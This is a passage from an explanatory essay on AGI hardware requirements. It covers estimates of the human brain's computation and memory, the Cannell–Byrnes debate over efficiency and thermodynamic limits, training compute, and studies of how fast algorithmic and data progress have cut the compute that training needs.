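Language models also largely lack continual learning. Developers train a model and then release it with fixed weights. It can use the information in its prompt and consult notes from earlier work without changing its weights, which is enough for many tasks. But nobody has shown that notes can replace the expertise a person builds over years in a job.

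How much these two gaps matter depends on the definition of AGI. The critic's definition requires human-like data efficiency, so a system that did every job perfectly after reading the whole internet would not count as AGI. Under a definition based on intellectual work, slow learning matters only where the work requires learning something new from a few examples. A lot of work requires this, including most research, so the gaps are a good reason to doubt that AGI already exists, but a weaker reason to think it is decades away.

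To show that AGI is very far off, sceptics also have to argue that the missing abilities will take a long time to develop. The critic thought a new paradigm was extremely unlikely to go from conception to AGI within seven years. A commenter replied that language models had gone from an obscure paper in 2018 to passing almost any written exam in about that time, which would have sounded absurd in advance. The critic answered that seven years of progress still hadn't produced AGI. That is true, but the same method went from GPT-1 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in eight years, so it is hard to be nearly certain about what a new paradigm could do in a similar time.

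Hardware might slow the search for a new method. If the brain performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a commonly quoted figure, each experiment with a brain-sized system running at full speed would need about 1,000 H100s. Few researchers with unproven ideas could get that many.

Yet a long wait would make hardware-light AGI more likely when AGI arrived, because computers would be cheaper by then. If the price of computation kept halving every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, the cost of ten H100s' worth of computing power would fall from $340,000 to about $80 in thirty years.

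## How much computation the human brain performs

The brain runs on about 20 watts and is the only known system that can do all the intellectual work people do, so it is the obvious source of evidence about how much hardware an AGI would need. If a computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do everything a brain does, an AGI with the right software would need no more than that to think at human speed.

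The brain can provide only an upper bound of this kind. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You could calculate that 100,000 bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but you still wouldn't know whether a better design needed far fewer.

### Four ways to estimate it

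Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for his report, which Cotra's forecast drew on. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the speed of one H100 or five RTX 5090s, is enough to match the brain. He gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, or two thirds of the speed of Colossus 2.

The method he trusts most, which he calls mechanistic, counts the signals between brain cells. A neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre that branches to other neurons. The fibre meets each of them at a synapse, where the spike makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to send a spike of its own. Processes inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the chemistry.

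The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates assumed an average near that rate. But spikes use a lot of energy. A 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie found that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and put the true average in the cortex at about 0.16. Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1:

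10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second

In the simplest model, each signal that crosses a synapse takes one operation, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations in case synapses do something more complicated, so his range for the brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires would take a similar amount of computation, and he thinks learning plausibly would too. The brain also uses other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, but most of these are slower or less precise, and he expects them to add little.

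This range assumes that a synapse needs no computation when no spike is arriving. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, and each update might take several operations. Some researchers have trained neural networks to imitate a single neuron in detail, and one such model could imply 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Even so, Carlsmith finds the arguments for a figure below his range more convincing than those for one above it, because neurons are noisy and often redundant, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch.

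The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need 10⁹ calculations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. The brain is a thousand to a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or another measure, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's summary of his findings, notes that neural networks that predict the retina's output need far more computation. Scaling those up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

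Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation from the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second, which is roughly how fast people can recognise them. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to guess how much of the brain does comparable work and how many times more computation human-level recognition would take, and he calls these inputs "very made-up". His estimates range from 10¹³ FLOP/s (assuming a tenth of the entire visual cortex and a factor of 10) to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (assuming 1% of the primary visual cortex and a factor of 1,000).

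A third approach uses physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A machine running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, enough for about 10²¹ ordinary 8-bit operations. This isn't a strict limit, because the brain might do useful work without anything resembling those operations, and it is probably far too high. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that it was like using the world's population to put an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. He still found it a helpful answer to people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

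Finally, one can compare how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts estimated how many signals cross the brain's connections each second, then converted that rate to FLOP/s using the typical ratio in supercomputers, which is 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each signal per second. Christiano compared the brain with a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and found that the chip moved information at least as well. Carlsmith didn't check either estimate.

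| Method | Evidence | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes arriving at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Moravec's estimate for the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit | Heat released by erasing bits | At most about 10²¹ |
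| Communication | AI Impacts' comparison with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication | Christiano's comparison with a V100 | 10¹⁴ or less |

Neuroscientists know too little about the brain to narrow the estimates much. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has existed since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and change every part of it, but the methods didn't reveal how it processed information. These failures are a reason to distrust any precise figure for the brain, but they don't suggest that the true figure is high, because simulating 302 neurons or a 6502 takes little computation.

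The estimate also depends on how much detail the simulation reproduces. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain would take from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for a model that tracked single molecules. Their estimate for a network of individual spiking neurons was 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the commonly quoted figure mentioned earlier. An AGI has to match the brain's abilities, which may take far less computation than simulating its inner workings.

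### Byrnes's case for one graphics card

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic sum but favours the low end at each step. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better estimate than 10¹⁵, and he traces the higher figure partly to calculations that wrongly gave every neuron as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses every second. At one operation per spike, the brain performs at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ of an RTX 4090 graphics card. At 100 operations per spike, it performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which would take 12 to 120 of these cards to match.

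He has two main reasons for choosing one operation. First, according to one theory, neurons in the cortex do little more to combine their inputs than check whether certain groups of synapses are active together. A computer could do that with simple logic, in less than one operation per event. Second, he thinks simulating neurons is a wasteful way to run whatever algorithm they carry out. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers with vastly less work than it would need to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them.

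The Super Nintendo games console of 1990, for example, ran at about 3 megahertz. A PC processor running a thousand times faster could barely reproduce it perfectly at full speed, but less faithful programs had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that an engineer who understood the brain's algorithm could manage with a hundredth of the computation needed to simulate neurons, though he says he offers no justification for that number.

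The comparison also shows that his estimate depends on which details of the cortex can be left out. The people who wrote the fast programs could tell which details to leave out because they knew what a games console was supposed to do, but nobody yet knows this about the cortex.

David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, thinks each synapse needs about 1,000 operations a second, which would bring the brain to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He attributes most of this to learning, because the chemical changes that adjust a synapse seem to him complicated and fast. His figure would be much lower without new learning, but that doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Byrnes thinks a real AGI must keep learning as it works. Byrnes expects the extra computation to be small because he guesses that learning matters for fewer than one spike in a hundred.

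### How much a brain needs to remember

However fast a card is, the AGI also has to fit in its memory. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult has learned at most about 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. He guessed that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores things a language model also stores, such as vocabulary, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and he guessed that it held 100 times more of this sort of information than any person. That implies one gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex, and so ten for all of it. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about the same amount.

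One commenter objected that this comes close to assuming the answer, because it takes for granted that a 2022 language model already contains everything needed for human-level language, and determining what is needed is the hardest part of the question.

At 10¹¹ bits, the brain would have a thousand synapses for every bit it has learned. Byrnes offers two explanations. The visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas a computer can store one edge detector and use it everywhere. Synapses do calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations might need a thousand synapses.

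An RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it could go through 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. Byrnes's revised limit of 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit on the card, which holds only 24. But people seem to use very little of their memory at any one moment. For example, someone may look at a painting and not notice that it resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing, which wouldn't happen if the brain constantly checked everything it knew. If an AGI worked the same way, a PC could keep most of the AGI's knowledge in slower storage and load it onto the card when needed.

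### Cannell's reply

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and graphics hardware, accepts that about 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses each second, but he disagrees about what it takes to reproduce them on a graphics card.

These cards reach their advertised speed only when they multiply large, full grids of numbers. The brain's wiring is sparse, meaning that most possible connections between neurons don't exist. Cannell estimates that a full grid covering the brain's connections would have at least 10¹⁵ entries, nearly all of them zero. Processing this grid 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 1,200 RTX 4090s.

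Memory speed is a separate limit. A graphics card normally fetches a number from memory once and uses it on many inputs at the same time, but a single mind has only one set of inputs, so the card has to fetch about one byte for every operation. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, that would mean reading memory 100 times faster than an RTX 4090 can, so it would take 100 cards even if the arithmetic took no time.

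A brain-sized network would also need enough memory to store its connections. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that a synapse holds about five bits, so 10¹⁴ synapses would hold about 60 terabytes. He calculates that storing a network of this size would take about 1,000 graphics cards. Those cards could run about 1,000 copies at once, because all the copies would use the same stored connections. So even by his figures, each AGI would need only about one card's worth of arithmetic. But running a single copy would still take about 1,000 cards, which a company could afford but a hobbyist couldn't.

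Byrnes answers that an AGI needn't copy the brain neuron by neuron. Neurons in the cortex form closely connected groups of about 100, called minicolumns, and a programmer who knew what a minicolumn does could directly write code that does the same thing. The brain may represent an idea by a particular scattered set of active neurons, where a computer could use a serial number. Neurons are also so slow that the brain has to avoid calculations with more than a few steps in a row, a problem that chips don't have.

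Cannell thinks compressing the brain in this way would make it slower to use. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, but a computer has to run the whole network to find what is at a single point. With a much larger indexed file, it can find the answer in a few steps. He thinks the brain uses a great many synapses so that it can do less work for each thought.

If that were true, the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than a compact language model does, and Byrnes argues that it doesn't. Running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations. If the whole cortex performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of it does comparable work, and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, the brain uses 3 × 10¹² operations on the thought, ten times as many as GPT-3. Cannell's comparison of learning favours the brain. He estimates that the brain's language areas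 learn with about 10²² operations, while GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ to train. Neither comparison is very reliable, since nobody knows how many steps of a language model amount to a human thought.

Byrnes is right that engineers don't have to copy neurons, and existing programs recognise speech, label images and write text with far less than 60 terabytes. But none of these programs is an AGI, and most stop learning after release. Spare capacity may matter most for learning, because a large network can hold many weak hypotheses until the evidence favours one. Byrnes conceded this point in his 2024 corrections.

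One card is therefore a reasonable estimate for someone who has discovered the simple algorithm that Byrnes thinks the cortex uses. Someone who understood the brain only well enough to imitate its wiring would need something closer to Cannell's estimate of a hundred to a thousand or so cards.

### Whether the brain is near the limits of physics

Cannell argues more broadly in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain, given its size, is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency that physics allows. Yudkowsky had estimated that it was about half a million times less efficient than the limit. If Cannell is right, chips can't do much more computation per watt than the brain, and hardware improvements will run out at around the point where AGI becomes affordable. Yudkowsky's estimate implies that hardware could become far more efficient than any brain.

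Landauer's minimum at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell argues that this applies only to a switch that is wrong half the time, and that a reliable one needs about 1 electronvolt. Synapses work with continuous signals, and he estimates that multiplying two such signals to 8-bit accuracy takes about 100,000 charged particles. He also counts the energy that brains and chips lose in their wiring, which he models as a chain of tiny segments that each use energy when a signal passes through.

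*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil, disputes each step of Cannell's argument. A device can use a lot of energy to store a bit reliably and then recover most of it when erasing the bit. The minimum energy needed to multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally is below 0.32 electronvolts, whereas Cannell's estimate for a synapse was about 6,000. Physics sets no minimum energy for moving information. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

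Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy in each bit they erase. Recovering it would take a reversible computer, and hardly anyone is working on those. The physicist David Wolpert lends this reply some support. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records that physicists in his field regard one form of reversible computing as a non-starter. Wolpert also thought the brain's huge energy use was a reason to presume evolution had optimised its efficiency. But in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, another physicist, thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation was anywhere near Landauer's limit.

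A 2023 prize contest for technical arguments about Cannell's claims attracted more than 100 comments. One winner calculated from the specifications of an ordinary coaxial cable, the kind that carries radio signals, that it could carry a bit while losing about 0.05 femtojoules (0.05 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per millimetre, 200 times less than the minimum Cannell had proposed. Byrnes, who also won a prize, rejected the idea of a wire as a chain of separate segments. In a wire 0.1 millimetres long, the voltage rises everywhere at practically the same time, so no segment has to copy a bit from the one before. The organiser had given a talk on Cannell's ideas but became "much more skeptical" of them after the contest, according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023).

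Cannell's critics had the better argument about fundamental physics. His claim about conventional hardware is more defensible, because today's chips do, for engineering reasons, lose about as much energy in their wiring as he said.

The dispute matters less to whether AGI could run on little hardware than either side's language suggests. Byrnes points out that a chip using 1,000 times as much energy as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $2 an hour, much less than the minimum wage where he lives. The limits also apply only to hardware, not to algorithms. The brain could perform each operation with almost perfect efficiency and still use far more operations than the task requires. Artificial neural networks often have this kind of excess, and engineers can remove much of a network without changing what it does.

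### The computation in a childhood

The discussion so far concerns running an AGI. The same estimates also cover the computation that goes into training a brain, because a brain learns while doing its ordinary work.

At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations in its first 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. GPT-4's training run would then have used 20 to 200 times as many operations, and GPT-6 Astra's about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) gives a slightly wider range for the brain, 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations over 30 years. The median for Cotra's lifetime anchor, 10²⁸, is much higher because it is a forecast of what the algorithms of 2020 would need, not a measurement of the brain.

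Byrnes guesses that training the next paradigm would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-4's total. That is a fifth of the lower childhood figure and a fiftieth of the higher one. The guess is still consistent with his view of the brain, because he treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a generous upper bound, and a brain that needed only 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would perform 2 × 10²² operations in 10⁹ seconds. But for the guess to be right, either the brain's true requirement must be that low or an AGI must learn faster than a child.

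The table shows how long each amount would take at the hardware's theoretical peak speed. The last row uses Cannell's figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a graphics card that must also process all the missing connections.

| Basis | Training compute | One RTX 5090 | Ten H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 3 years | 23 days | 6 hours |
| Childhood at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10²³ FLOP | 15 years | 4 months | 28 hours |
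| Childhood at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 150 years | 3 years | 12 days |
| Childhood at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 15,000 years | 320 years | 3 years |

If a gaming card can only just run a brain-like AGI at human speed, training one on it would take as long as a childhood, unless the algorithm learns much more efficiently than people do. So even if Byrnes is right about running an AGI on a single card, that card would be poorly suited to creating one. Researchers also need many attempts, and few would wait 15 years for each result. At the lower estimates of the brain's computation, a few dozen data-centre chips would make training practical, and a small company could afford them.

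Memory could make training much slower. Cannell estimates that a 30-year childhood also involves moving 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes in and out of memory. An RTX 4090 would take more than 3,000 years to move even the lower amount. Language models largely avoid this problem because they process many pieces of text at once, so the card can fetch each number once and use it for all of them. A brain-like system could do the same if many copies of it had different experiences and pooled what they learned, but nobody knows how well this would work for an algorithm that learns as a child does.

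A faster computer can speed up only some kinds of learning. An AI running on one can go through books, videos and simulated worlds more quickly, but it can't speed up a conversation with a person or a laboratory experiment.

Language models also need far more material than people do, perhaps 1,000 lifetimes' worth for GPT-4, according to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. Cannell sees this as a choice between using the same computation to train a brain-sized network on one lifetime of experience and using it to train a network a hundredth of that size for much longer. He thinks the smaller network gains more factual knowledge, and the larger one more of the flexible intelligence that human experts have. He expects AGI to need about as much training compute as GPT-4, which is 1,000 times Byrnes's guess but far less than the largest recent models used.

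### The part of the training that evolution did

The childhood figures may be too low because babies don't start from nothing. Their brains were shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and Cotra's evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP is based on that process. If developing an AGI required repeating much of it, a childhood's worth of computation would be far too little.

The genome is far too small to list the strengths of the brain's connections. Cannell estimates that the brain can store about 80,000 times as much information as the genome. Evolution's contribution is therefore more like the research that produced a new design than the training of one model. Just as the developers of a language model don't have to repeat the years of work that led to the transformer, nobody would have to repeat evolution once somebody had found a brain-like design.

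The genome can still encode a lot of detail, and researchers disagree about how much of it matters. Byrnes thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Open Philanthropy that evolution works by adding complexity and the brain works because it is so complicated. If De Schutter is right, engineers who left out most of that complexity might get a system that learned much more slowly than a child, or not at all.

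Finding the design by trial and error would also take compute. If each attempt needed a full childhood of learning, at 10²³ FLOP, a thousand attempts would take 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus 2 could do that in less than a day at its theoretical peak, but it would be far too much for a gaming card. Researchers could reduce the total by testing most ideas on small networks or over short periods of learning, as they do with language models, if those tests showed whether an idea would work at full size. Without this shortcut, somebody with a large cluster would probably find the design first, and people with a few chips could use it afterwards.

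## How fast training has become cheaper

AGI that needs little hardware might not require a new theory of the brain. If researchers kept improving the efficiency of today's methods for long enough, a training run that now fills a data centre might fit on a few chips. How long that would take depends on how fast efficiency improves, and estimates of the yearly gain differ by more than a factor of five.

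### How to measure a saving

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much training compute it took to reach a fixed level of performance at different dates. The most direct way is to train old and new designs side by side. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They used public code to train later networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test pictures, and counted the operations this took. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed half as many operations for each pass through the training pictures and 22 times fewer passes, which gives the 44-fold reduction in training compute that Cotra later relied on.

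Even this measurement depends on how long AlexNet's developers chose to train it. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if they had stopped there, the measured reduction in compute would have been 30-fold. The rate also varies between tasks. The compute needed for translation fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months, while for image recognition it halved every 16 months.

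Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates progress because it starts counting only once somebody has reached the target, so it leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible. They suggest that matching AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, by simply enlarging an earlier game-playing program could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute.

Retraining the leading language models would be extremely expensive, so researchers usually estimate progress from the published results of existing models. One method is to plot the training compute of equally capable models against their release dates and fit a line, whose slope gives the yearly reduction in compute. This requires few assumptions, but often only a handful of models are equally capable, so a single pair can distort the result. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed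 about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from this pair alone would imply a 244-million-fold reduction in a year.

The other method is to fit an equation relating compute, capability and time to a large set of models. It can use models of every size, but it gives the wrong answer if the equation is wrong. The largest models also tend to be the newest, which makes it hard to tell how much of their success comes from size and how much from better techniques. If capability is measured by benchmark scores, training towards the test can also look like greater efficiency under either method.

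### The estimates

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* fits an equation of this kind to about a hundred image-recognition models and reports that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, another standard collection. In simplified notation, their equation is

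L = A / (N · e^(gt))^α + B / (D · e^(ht))^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the data. The equation treats better methods as if they enlarged the model and its training text by a fixed percentage each year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows by a factor of e^(g+h) a year.

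They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year and about 22,000 over the whole period. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the saving over ten years could be anywhere from about 340-fold to 100-million-fold. The estimate covers only pretraining.

Researchers still use this result widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study and gives a range of two to six times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 8.4-month figure in its baseline.

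Some companies have better methods than others at any given time, but the equation assumes that everyone's are equally good. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could make the estimate much too low or much too high. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, some of the gain from their methods is attributed to the data, and the estimate is too low. If good methods let companies succeed with less data, the estimate is too high. In simulations with a true growth rate of 45% a year, the estimate could be 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias.

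Whitfill also found some evidence that the published estimate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. β matters because the equation expresses each year's improvement as an equivalent amount of extra data. Suppose better methods reduce the data part of the loss by 4% in a year. Getting the same reduction from data alone would take 2.8 times as much data if β is 0.04, but only 12% more if β is 0.37. If 0.37 is correct, the estimated growth rate would be about nine times too high.

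If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the 22,000-fold saving would shrink to about threefold, which is hard to reconcile with the 61-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown found in translation alone. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The true correction is probably much smaller, but the result still depends heavily on one doubtful assumption.

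Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. Models soon reach the top of any one benchmark, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

C = k · ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. Models within a generation share a training recipe, so differences between them should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies a yearly saving of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

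The estimated saving depends heavily on the choice of models and method. The first Llama generation gives a saving of a factor of 5 per year, the second gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Estimating k from all the models together gives about 3, while a simple regression on compute and release date gives 20. Drawing lines through models of similar capability gives a median of 10, but individual lines range from 2 to 400.

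Anson Ho, lead author on both language-model studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. His best guess was a saving in training compute of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this includes post-training, the reinforcement learning and other training done after pretraining. Early reasoning models gave roughly a tenfold saving on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Ho also compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that took the same compute to train but did much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The trend among comparable models implies a saving of 2- to 5-fold a year.

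| Source | Performance measure | Yearly saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | None given |
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho), 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

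According to *The Closing Window* (2026), published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling go as high as a factor of 60 per year.

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better methods make openly available models about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year at a fixed level of performance on difficult science questions. That is close to the 2024 estimate for training. But Byrnes attributes most of this saving to distillation from ever-better large models. If that is right, the saving doesn't confirm that training from scratch is becoming cheaper at the same rate.

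### What the savings consist of

GPT-2 came out in 2019, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar.

Part of the explanation may be that these estimates count any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, not just better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists measure productivity, as the economic growth left over after accounting for labour and capital.

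In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes tries to break down this leftover progress, though he says he has no experience of training language models. He sets aside the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against training data. He estimates that all other improvements to the core algorithm since 2018 amount to less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, account for up to a factor of three. Five smaller changes that MIT researchers tested account for less than a factor of 1.5, and he allows a factor of two for ideas they didn't test.

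One commenter thought this was too low. The MIT researchers had tested only a few changes, and the commenter listed more than a dozen others from recent Chinese models. One of them, a training method called Muon, might save a factor of two by itself. One of the MIT researchers replied that their study covered progress only up to mid-2023. After receiving comments, Byrnes raised his own estimate from 3–5 to 10.

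Other inventions allow models to work with much longer texts. Beyond a certain length, the original transformer needed so much memory that chips could do hardly any useful calculation. A 2019 redesign made longer texts practical but reduced performance, and later versions recovered most of the loss. Byrnes thinks these inventions are very important but doesn't know how to express them as a saving in compute.

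Engineers also adapt training programs to particular machines. For example, a technique called FlashAttention made some training runs three times faster. Byrnes thinks work like this could make a hastily written program perhaps 20 times faster. He thinks the gains can't keep compounding, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity and a number can't take up less than one bit.

Figures collected by a commenter suggest that much of this work only offsets the efficiency lost when training on larger clusters. Training ran at 30% of the theoretical maximum speed on a single chip in 2019, 46% on 6,000 chips in 2022 and 39% on 32,000 chips in 2025.

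This kind of progress is easy to count twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that better methods were improving efficiency about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that part of this is really growth in hardware. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' capacity, then buy more chips and fall to 40% because the connections between them can't keep up. If its engineers get back to 60%, they make the larger cluster 1.5 times faster, but multiplying that by the growth in the number of chips overstates the total gain.

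Byrnes puts some other advances in a separate category because he doesn't think they can be properly measured as efficiency. They include reinforcement learning, step-by-step reasoning, processing images and using software tools. A commenter disagreed, since a small model with reinforcement learning can match a much larger one without it. Ho's tenfold figure for reasoning models supports the commenter. But if no earlier model of any size could do a task, there is no old training cost to compare with the new one.

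Byrnes also thinks the 8.4-month estimate largely results from how Ho and colleagues calculated it. The transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the size of the training run. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only built bigger models, the calculation could still have shown steady algorithmic progress. According to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, such scale-dependent improvements account for most pretraining gains over the past decade.

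### The case for better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge says he thinks better data explains a large share of what people call algorithmic progress. He compares Llama 2 with a newer model, Qwen3, which performs far better even though he considers their designs and training methods practically identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills benchmarks measure. Millidge compares this to intensive coaching for an exam, which can raise a child's marks a great deal without making the child more talented.

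AI companies spend heavily on data. Millidge put the revenues of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, apparently mostly from large AI laboratories. He took the need for so many human examples as a sign that models lack "the critical core of learning that an actual AGI must possess". If he is right, these gains could make models much better at familiar tasks without bringing AGI much closer.

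Millidge said his evidence was thin and suggested testing the idea by training old and new designs on old and new data, using the same amount of compute each time. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han did this on a small scale in 2026 and reported the results in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a public model design and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which an RTX 5090 could do in about 13 hours at its theoretical peak.

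On a set of ten fairly easy tests, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The product of these is 44, but the newest data and design together reduced compute by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 per year. The combined saving may therefore not equal the product of the separate savings.

Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, and poor text wastes it, while a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same material many times. Many design improvements were valuable because they kept large training runs from failing, a benefit that experiments this small can't show. Most of the text collections were also selected from the same crawl of the web, and more careful selection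 can improve results only up to a point.

The choice of test matters too. Training on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, gave worse results than training on an older collection of web pages. Patel and Han think this is because their tests consist mostly of questions in ordinary English. Tests of programming might have favoured different data.

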